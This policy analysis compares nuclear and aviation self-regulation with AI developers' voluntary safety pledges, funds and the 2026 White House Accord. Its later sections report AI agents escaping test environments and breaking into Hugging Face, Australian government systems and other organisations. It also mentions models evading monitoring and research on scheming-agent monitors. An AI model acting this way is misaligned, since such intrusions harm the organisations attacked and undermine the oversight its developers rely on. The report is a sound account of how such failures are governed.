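INPO's staff study the operating data that each plant submits every month and observe the plant at busy times, such as refueling shutdowns, before a team visits about every two years. A full review has usually involved 18 to 25 experts, including people who do the same jobs at other companies' plants. Since 2021 INPO has made smaller visits between full reviews, and it sends more people to plants that are doing badly.

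The team watches employees at work and puts control-room crews through simulated emergencies. It compares what it sees with written standards that often go beyond federal rules. It then gives the plant an overall score on a five-point scale and presents the results to the owner's chief executive. The inspectors may also pass on impressions they can't fully document, so the company can deal with a problem before it affects the plant's performance.

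INPO then checks whether the company has fixed the weaknesses. A poor performer gets more visits and a recovery plan. If its owner doesn't cooperate, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the owner's chief executive and then to the owner's board. INPO can ultimately suspend the company's membership.

The reports are confidential because plant staff might not speak frankly if a newspaper or a competitor could read their answers. Members promise not to use INPO's information for competitive advantage. However, if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the owner hasn't reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

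### Pressure from other owners and from an insurer

In a closed session at INPO's annual conference for senior executives, the chief executives see a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Responsible Care also relied on peer pressure but achieved little. One difference is that chemical companies originally assessed themselves, whereas INPO's scores come from inspectors who have visited the plant.

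Another difference is how much one company's accident could harm the rest. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, describes INPO's record as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the owners' belief that a disaster at any one plant would threaten them all, which gave them a selfish reason to care how other companies ran their reactors.

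Peer pressure sometimes needed help from the government. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an episode from Rees's book in which INPO got two top executives at a plant owner dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Trout also cites Gunningham and Rees, who later argued that the constant threat of stricter regulation was crucial to sustaining self-regulation.

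INPO's scores also affect what members pay for insurance. Members have told INPO to send its inspection reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL looks for problems that could affect whether it will insure a plant, and uses INPO's findings when setting premiums. It sells policies only to INPO members, so an owner that left INPO would lose access to this insurance. In the worked model's terms, the partnership rewards good performance as well as signing up.

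When the Three Mile Island accident happened, reactor owners were already insured against claims from the public by American Nuclear Insurers, which is owned by shareholders rather than by the companies it insures. Trout takes this as a sign that mutual insurers are better at getting companies to act together, but one accident is weak evidence, and nobody knows how many there would have been without that insurance. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, and so has an interest in the argument.

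Sharing the cost of accidents was not enough either. In 1975 Congress made all reactor owners help pay for any very large accident, but only after it happened. The owners did not set up an effective self-regulatory body until they had seen a disaster.

### What happened to nuclear performance

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010, they had run above 90% of their maximum output for three years (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, Claims Journal, 2010). At the end of 2024, the typical plant could produce more than 93% of its maximum output, though this is a slightly different measure. INPO also reports that workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents are close to record lows.

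Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows. INPO also admits that it is having difficulty meeting its goal of halving the number of serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level.

These figures measure reliability better than they measure the risk of disaster. A well-run plant probably has fewer emergency shutdowns but could still have a serious hidden fault. The lack of another meltdown at an American power plant since 1979 is also limited evidence that the risk is low. If the whole industry had a 1% chance of a meltdown each year, it would still have a 64% chance of getting through 45 years without one.

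It is even harder to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every American reactor owner joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Foreign reactors aren't a clean comparison either, because a similar international association has arranged peer reviews since the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

The government changed its approach at the same time. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes reforms by the NRC alongside the industry's own, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises the increase in regulation and enforcement. Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor that runs for more hours sells more electricity. Even INPO's Jeff Place gave power company staff "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), and named several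 other industry bodies that had helped.

INPO's own examples don't establish whether its interventions improve performance. In 2016 it noticed that mistakes by reactor operators were becoming more common. It made more than 20 special visits to the plants responsible and issued new guidance, and performance improved. INPO may well have caused the improvement, but it acted when the figures were unusually bad, and such figures often improve by themselves.

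Peer inspection probably helped, because outside experts who watch people at work can spot faults that local managers miss. It may not have raised owners' total safety spending, since INPO's dues are new spending only to the extent that owners would not otherwise have paid for similar inspections and training.

### How the aviation team chose its measures

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. In February 1997, a White House commission called for an 80% reduction in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) that year to pursue the goal. Its members came to include Boeing, Airbus, airline associations, engine makers, unions for pilots and air traffic controllers, NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation.

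Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the process in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST first compiled a record of accidents from 1987 to 1996 and sorted them by type. It then began with the types that killed the most people, such as crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground.

For that type, a team of specialists studied ten detailed accident reports. They reconstructed each sequence of events, listed what had gone wrong at each step, and proposed 106 ways to prevent it. They then scored each proposal for how well it would have worked.

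Another team then assessed whether each measure was practical, considering the technology, the cost, how soon companies could act, and whether the public would accept the change. It favoured measures that didn't need a long regulatory process. For each measure it kept, it set out who would do what, by when and at what cost. A similar study of landing accidents produced 192 more proposals. CAST reduced the two sets to 13 projects.

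A permanent group of analysts ranked projects by how much risk each would remove and compared this with its cost. Senior officials with the authority to commit their member organisations then decided which projects to adopt. CAST expected every member to support an agreed measure, but membership remained voluntary. By October 2007 CAST had approved 65 projects and completed 40.

CAST estimated that its measures would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. If that is even roughly right, companies needed little extra reward. They lacked knowledge of which measures were worth the money, and confidence that the rest of the industry would do its part. CAST's approach is closer to the theory behind the Asia-Pacific climate partnership than to a subsidy, but CAST gave companies a ranked list with named tasks instead of a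 handbook.

### Whether the team met its 80% goal

CAST's analysts estimated in 2007 that their measures had cut risk by 73%. They scored each past accident for severity, then estimated how much the measures would have reduced the risk of that accident, given how far companies had adopted them.

Suppose the record contains two accidents, one that killed everyone on board (a score of 1) and one that killed a quarter of them (0.25). If the safety measures would have had an 80% chance of preventing the first and a 20% chance of preventing the second, they remove 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 out of a total of 1.25, or 68% of the risk. If only half of all flights had adopted the measures, the figure would be 34%. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) still weights accidents in a similar way. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents with a total risk of 13.9 full planeloads.

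The better-known figure is an 83% fall, which SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes to the team's measures. NHTSA (2016), the American road safety agency, gives the same figure for 1998 to 2008, but credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The 83% therefore seems to describe the whole improvement in airline safety, while the 73% is an estimate of what CAST's measures contributed.

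The two figures also measure something different from the original goal. The White House commission wanted fewer fatal accidents for a given amount of flying, so a crash that killed two people would count the same as one that killed 200. A measure of fatality risk gives the larger crash more weight.

Even the 73% does not measure additionality, because airlines might have adopted some of the measures without CAST. In 2000, for example, the FAA issued a rule requiring airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. The estimate also depends on the judgment of CAST's own experts about past accidents.

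There are still good reasons to think that CAST made flying safer. The 2000 GAO report *Aviation Safety* found that the wider government initiative that CAST was part of was addressing problems behind more than three-quarters of fatal airline accidents from 1988 to 1997. CAST also assigned each measure to particular organisations and tracked whether they carried it out, while the Asia-Pacific partnership mostly counted projects.

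### Protection for people who report incidents

Pilots often know about dangers that have not yet caused an accident, but they may keep quiet if a report could cost them their licence. So NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA since 1976, and it removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days will normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and pilots can't rely on it if the FAA has found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

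Many airlines also have programmes in which representatives of the company, the union and the FAA review employees' reports together. They usually respond to an honest mistake with training instead of punishment.

Companies need protection as well. Members of CAST can't pass on another member's sensitive data without that member's permission. Airlines, manufacturers and the FAA also meet twice a year to discuss safety problems "in a protected environment", according to slides published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. CAST's analysts assess many of the risks raised at these meetings. This lets the team act on near misses, whereas its first studies could begin only after fatal accidents.

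Collecting incident reports improves safety only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators later counted more than 15,000 incidents involving airliners and helicopters near the airport since 2021, and members of Congress from both parties asked why the FAA had not dealt with the danger, as Air Freight News reported.

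### How much depended on the regulator

The NRC can revoke a reactor's licence, and the FAA can ground an airline. INPO and CAST supplemented these powers, and nobody has tested either partnership without them. Their record therefore does not establish that companies will protect the public without being forced to.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when oversight weakens. One aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The FAA had left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly inadequate.

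It would be unfair to count the two crashes as a failure of CAST's measures. CAST was not responsible for approving the aircraft, and both crashes involved foreign airlines, so they fall outside the American accident record on which the team based its estimates. But Boeing and the FAA had belonged to CAST for years, and cooperating there did not stop them from making serious mistakes elsewhere. CAST's early method was also poorly suited to catching this kind of fault, because it looked for the causes of past accidents and the software was new.

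The crashes also suggest that one company's accident does not always harm every company. The whole industry suffers if the public blames the technology, but rivals may benefit if the blame falls on the manufacturer. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, which hurt Boeing and the airlines that had bought it, but Airbus could go on selling and delivering its own aircraft. After Fukushima, by contrast, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

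Shared exposure can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. Trout describes how other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, which they did. This pressure was meant to protect the industry's reputation and did not make any reactor safer.

### Which conditions AI developers share

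AI developers are also partly exposed to one another's failures. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one developer's failure directly harmed a company that many others rely on. Trout expects a much larger AI accident to damage the whole industry's reputation, because the public may not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. This prediction is untested because no AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island has happened yet. The public could instead blame one company, as it did with Boeing.

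Careful AI developers would have reason to worry about the others, since the Future of Life Institute's grades for AI companies vary widely. INPO could put pressure on the worst nuclear plants because their owners were all members. A partnership of only the best-rated AI developers would have no such influence over the companies most likely to embarrass its members.

The biggest difference from nuclear power and airlines is that American AI developers don't need a licence to train or release a model, so there is no licence for a regulator to revoke. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a model off the European market, but that power is newer and less familiar than the FAA's power to ground an airline. Without a comparable threat in the United States, an AI partnership would have to rely more on its rewards.

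AI failures are also less visible. A plane crash is impossible to hide, and American investigators can examine flight data and maintenance records and interview staff. A model that deceives its users or helps a criminal may leave no obvious sign. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes giving a government agency access to the information it needs to find the cause of an AI incident, and the power to make developers fix it. Like the aviation system, this would be more than a voluntary partnership.

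Protected reporting would be easier to copy. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting from liability under the AI Act and have independent bodies investigate. The paper notes that aviation accepts that some failures will happen but invests heavily in learning from each one, and that those who oversee AI models in use have yet to make the same commitment. AI developers could start with near misses, such as a model that tries to evade its monitoring during a test, so they would not need a record of fatal accidents like the one CAST began with.

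Insurance is further off. Trout finds that AI insurance policies cover small and medium-sized accidents but not catastrophes. He suggests that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a mutual insurer like NEIL. The insurer could inspect its members and pay for safety research that benefits them all. But it would have to set premiums for disasters that have never happened, and the arrangement would no longer be voluntary if the law required developers to buy insurance.

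Competition would make peer inspection harder too. American power companies mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so inspectors from other plants had little to gain from what they saw. An engineer from a rival AI developer could learn training methods that are valuable to their employer. Airlines compete and still share safety data, but lessons about how to avoid flying into mountains give a rival little commercial advantage. AI developers would probably need inspectors who aren't employed by any of them.

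## Public safety pledges by AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have persuaded leading AI developers to sign four public safety pledges: two at the White House, one at a summit in Seoul and one in Paris. A developer that breaks a pledge usually loses only goodwill, whereas a reactor owner that leaves INPO loses access to an insurer. The pledges offered no money, computing power or legal protection, so they show what developers do when recognition is almost the only reward. They probably led some companies to publish safety documents sooner. Nothing on the public record shows that they raised safety spending, and most of the safety work that developers announced in 2026 followed accidents.

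| Pledge | Companies that signed | Notable absentees | Promise about research or spending | What signing brought | Stated penalty for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Mistral, xAI, every Chinese developer | To advance safety research and invest in security, with no amounts | Public credit and a voice in later rules | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first | Apple, DeepSeek, Nvidia (which joined later) | To keep investing in assessing and reducing risk, with no amounts | Public credit from the host governments | None |
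| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Microsoft, Amazon | No amounts, though audits and controls cost money | A White House ceremony and goodwill from an administration that opposes new rules | None |
| Paris call, November 2026 | 10 | Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | No amounts, though testing and reporting cost money | Public credit and a promise of clearer liability law | None |

### The White House and Seoul texts

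Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first pledge in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The text, which OpenAI reproduced in full, contains eight commitments. Companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to guard unreleased models against theft and to publish reports on what their models can and can't do. They also promised to advance research on how models reach their decisions (interpretability) and on making models harder to misuse. They didn't specify how much money, staff or computing power they would commit to this research, so a company that already had an interpretability team could keep its word without hiring anyone.

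The first version was also narrow in scope. Its commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, so a developer still catching up with OpenAI's GPT-4 promised little about testing its next model. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the developer's own best.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues, which gave them a reason to sign beyond good publicity. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, argued in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* that they wanted to help set the standards by which governments would later judge them. The linguist Emily Bender thought the vague wording might reflect what the companies were willing to accept. She also doubted that the promises to examine models' use of tools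 and ability to copy themselves dealt with real risks. Her doubt about tool use now looks mistaken, since the incidents of 2026 involved AI systems using tools to get into other organisations' computers.

The Seoul commitments reached further, with signatories including Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, as well as xAI and most of the big American developers. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. A framework states which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it will do as its models approach them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

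METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, Nvidia and the coding company Magic, had joined later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge made there doesn't explain those. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published in February 2025, the month of the deadline. This is the best evidence that any of the four pledges changed what companies did, and it concerns the only promise with a deadline and a result that anyone could check. Some of the six might have published anyway, and writing a framework is much easier than following it.

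### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledge. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests that followed the pledge's wording. The promise about societal risks, for example, became four tests: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company passed a test only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the test required. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

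The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 23% in its results, only because Palantir gets zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second. On either figure, most signatories published no evidence that they had kept this promise. The average for the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws was 34%. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, overstates the companies' performance because those without models that generate either passed automatically.

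These scores measure disclosure, so a developer that had excellent security but published nothing about it would score zero. The companies had promised to publish reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons for keeping its security arrangements secret.

The tests also can't measure how much companies invest in safety. Twelve of the 16 companies passed the test on advancing AI safety research, but on a yes-or-no test, a company with three safety researchers would get the same mark as one with three hundred.

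Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business already fitted the commitments better, which is the same selection bias that made the 33/50 pollution programme look effective. Without scores from before the pledge, or for developers that never signed, the study can't show what the pledge changed. Applying the 30 tests to Mistral and xAI over the same period would have been an easy first step.

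Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment led them to do anything they wouldn't have done otherwise. They also want commitments to state what evidence would count as success. Because the 2023 text was vague, even careful scorers reached odd results. Meta, for instance, passed the test on protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

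### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Some developers also made their own pledges, and Anthropic's was the most demanding. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. A pause could have cost the company far more than any research grant, so the pledge looked like strong evidence that a developer would voluntarily accept a large loss for safety.

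Anthropic removed that pledge in the third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it publishes plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if rivals kept going. A similar problem arises in the worked model when developers invest in safety regardless of what others do.

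Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, found the change understandable but worrying. He told TIME it showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also feared that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. A simpler objection is that any unilateral pledge that depends on competitors' behaviour should say so from the start. Anthropic's did not, although competition was already intense when the company made it in 2023.

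The reversal does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much. By September it was preparing a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, according to The Standard. The episode is still a reason to make such promises in public, because outsiders could see exactly what the company had dropped, which they could not have done if it had kept the same intention private.

### The 2026 incidents and the White House Accord

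The Accord came after a series of failures involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and members of Congress called for regulation.

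On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to use the administration's new name for AI, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its 308 words describe four layers of protection:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
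- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment.
- A committee of independent board members oversees the whole arrangement and receives everyone's reports.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord, including the phrase about hacking, which is plainly a response to the incidents. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which raises antitrust questions.

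The Accord is stricter than the 2023 commitments in some ways and looser in others. It is stricter because it calls for an auditor to examine a company's own controls and report to its board. The 2023 text had outside experts attack a company's models before release, but included no such audit. However, it listed the dangers that companies should test for and what their published reports should contain. The Accord has no such guidelines, Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told the Associated Press in a report that KSL published. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also names no common auditor and no single test method. A developer could therefore hire a lenient auditor, give it a narrow task and keep the results to itself without breaking its pledge.

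Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but its text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, replied that securities law and other existing laws would punish companies that failed to fix problems their auditors had found. He has a point, because a company can get into legal trouble for telling investors it has independent audits when it doesn't. But safety advocates told Reuters that such laws apply only after harm has happened. The laws also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a specific promise is easier to use against them in court.

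Signing the Accord brought the companies a ceremony, good publicity and, perhaps more valuably, the government's goodwill. Myers West thought they were getting only "grace from this government". In December 2025 Trump had signed an order aimed at blocking state AI regulations, and the Accord gave his administration something to cite when voters asked about safety. Even so, the FTC confirmed after the signing that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers.

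### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, most of them by video link. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies then signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Agents from one of the other companies had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier.

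The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit noted. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, and the US Treasury secretary joined the call, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists none of the three countries as signatories. Several companies that signed, such as the video company Synthesia, don't train frontier models. The call remains open to new members.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers of advanced models promised to tell the public about known risks, let qualified outsiders test their systems and build ways to shut them down. The signatories also promised to report serious incidents and publish test results, except sensitive ones, in a standard format in a shared public archive. The archive would make comparing developers much easier than it was for Wang and colleagues, who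 had to search hundreds of company documents. But it wouldn't show what anyone spends on safety, because it would contain test results rather than budgets.

The Paris call differs from a pledge by companies alone because governments also made promises. They plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, partly to give companies legal certainty. That certainty could be very valuable to a developer, but a clearer liability law would apply to Google as much as to OpenAI, so it gives no company a reason to sign. The French presidency's statement contained no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

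### Did pledges or incidents drive the new safety work?

The order of events suggests that the incidents, rather than the Accord, prompted the developers' safety measures. OpenAI extended the monitoring of its most capable models in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and before the Accord. In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would match the commitment. The Accord's request for outside evaluators came two and a half weeks later, after both companies had promised to admit them. When reporters asked what the companies were doing to carry out the Accord, their spokespeople repeated those plans.

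The earlier pledges had not led OpenAI to build the same protection in time. OpenAI had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments and had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study. That score covered documents up to the end of 2024 and was little evidence of how well the company could contain its agents, so the attack doesn't prove the study wrong. But the attack does show that a good record on public promises is little help in predicting the next failure.

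Incidents led to safety work partly through pressure from lawmakers, customers and, because Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, future investors. Some critics suspected that the two chief executives' calls for caution in September were aimed at investors and voters. That month California also became the first US state to set rules for independent auditors of AI products, so some signatories of the Accord may have expected to need auditors anyway.

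The Accord might still change how some companies are run. When asked about its response, Meta mentioned its updated standards for training and releasing models and its efforts to improve how its board is governed. The board work resembles the Accord's fourth layer and is less obviously a response to a technical failure than the updated standards are. Meta didn't say how much of this work began after the signing.

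The recent disclosures of escaped or intruding models came from the other three signatories, so Google, Nvidia and xAI offer a better test of the Accord's effect. If they now appoint outside auditors and board committees, the Accord is a more plausible cause than an accident of their own, although they may also have learned from their rivals' accidents. There is little evidence so far. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company already does appropriate testing and is working with others on shared norms. Nvidia and xAI did not answer reporters' questions.

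Even if the incidents caused the new work, pledges may help to keep it going. Public attention fades after an accident, and a company will find it more embarrassing to cancel an annual audit if it has promised one. Nobody will be able to judge whether pledges have this effect for a year or two.

### The dispute over binding rules

The Trump administration holds that companies should police themselves and that law enforcement agencies can deal with whatever goes wrong. Trump argues that restrictions would help Chinese competitors. His vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), a report from the day of the signing. This position is not fully settled. In June the president had ordered a voluntary system for government review of frontier models before their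 release, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), saw the Accord as a step in the other direction. The Accord also acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should make people more confident in the technology. Amodei also signed it, but his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went beyond internal controls and called for developers to coordinate the speed of their progress and for governments to cooperate internationally. His position follows from the same worry about competitors that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

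Former OpenAI staff have been more critical. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on the company's safety team, said the Accord was "no substitute for hard law" because it left companies so much freedom. He noted that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other, and argued that companies moving this fast are poorly placed to check themselves. Supporters of voluntary action, by contrast, usually cite its speed as an advantage over legislation. In the same week, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dispute shows why an internal team, the Accord's second layer, may find it hard to challenge its own employer.

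Representative Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, welcomed the idea of independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' chief executives. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, made a similar criticism, arguing that companies can pressure evaluators they hire. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, calling in December 2025 for a moratorium on building AI data centres to give democracy time to catch up with the technology.

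Khanna, Amodei and the text of the Accord all favour outside evaluators. The disagreement is about who should choose them, who should read their findings and what should happen after a bad report. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, three-quarters of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

### Australia's decision to legislate

Other governments have begun to lose patience with voluntary promises. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway called for mandatory safety testing before developers deploy advanced models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported 22 endorsements, including those of Mark Carney of Canada and Anthony Albanese of Australia. Finland, Norway and Canada signed the voluntary Paris call seven weeks later, presumably because they thought a weaker agreement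 now was better than none.

Australia's Albanese government announced on 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting, that it would legislate instead. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists what frontier developers would have to do to operate in the country: maintain security controls, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, notify the government rapidly of incidents, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. Most of these duties resemble promises that developers had already made in Seoul, Washington or Paris, but a new regulator, with technical advice from the Australian AI Safety Institute, could impose "significant penalties".

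An incident prompted this decision too. An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure of it inadequate. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to work towards sharing information about dangers with governments, but the pledge set no deadline and did not specify what to report. The government accepted the 18 recommendations from its review of the case. One was to consider compulsory reporting, within a fixed time, of cyber incidents and of models acting against their developers' intentions.

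The plan is still only an announcement. Piper Alderman found no draft law, no starting date and no definition of a frontier company, and the government has not said how large the penalties would be. A developer could respond by keeping its best models out of Australia, a much smaller market than the United States or the European Union.

The review also recommended looking into limits on how regulators could use what companies report about incidents and near misses. American pilots already have this kind of protection. The government's announcement of the new law did not mention such limits.

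## Research funds and computing given for AI safety

None of the four public pledges committed a company to spend a particular sum on safety. Some other voluntary arrangements do name an amount, so outsiders can at least ask who paid, who chose the research and what it produced. These amounts consist of cash, computing valued at the donor's own prices, and promises. The cash has paid outside researchers for work that many of them probably couldn't have done otherwise. No published evidence shows that these donations led any developer to spend more on safety in-house. The computing OpenAI promised was probably worth far more than the cash, but nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI provided it.

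### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded that July. The fund started with more than $10 million from the four companies and four philanthropic donors: the McGovern and Packard foundations, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's launch statement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, gives only the combined total and does not show how much the companies paid.

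The Forum called the fund an important part of keeping its members' 2023 White House commitments. The fund attached a sum of money to a pledge that had none, but because it was a way of keeping that pledge, the two shouldn't count as separate contributions to safety.

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first. The fund's advisory committee included independent experts, experts from AI companies, and people with grantmaking experience. The fund has made two rounds of awards, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the totals.

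| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or awarded | April 2024 | November 2025 |
| How researchers entered | By invitation | Through open calls, which drew over 100 proposals |
| Grants | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4 million | Over $5.2 million |
| Average grant | About $330,000 | About $470,000 |
| Main subjects | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |

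The AI Safety Fund's second round, a cybersecurity call (*RFP*, 2024), offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year and closed on 20 January 2025. Researchers received the money about ten months later, by which time developers had replaced many of the models that applicants had planned to study. A change of administrator may explain part of the delay, since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing and the Forum took over the fund.

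The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built it to find out whether a model could give practical help to someone doing dangerous experiments. In the 2025 paper that introduced the test, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The test is also a public good in the economic sense, since developers outside the Forum can use it. xAI, for example, reported a score on it in its 2025 model card for Grok 4.

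Another grant paid Nemesys Insights to write roughly 1,000 prompts that test whether models could help with bacterial weapons. The second-round projects include Apollo Research's monitor for scheming AI agents and a Morgan State University comparison of how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

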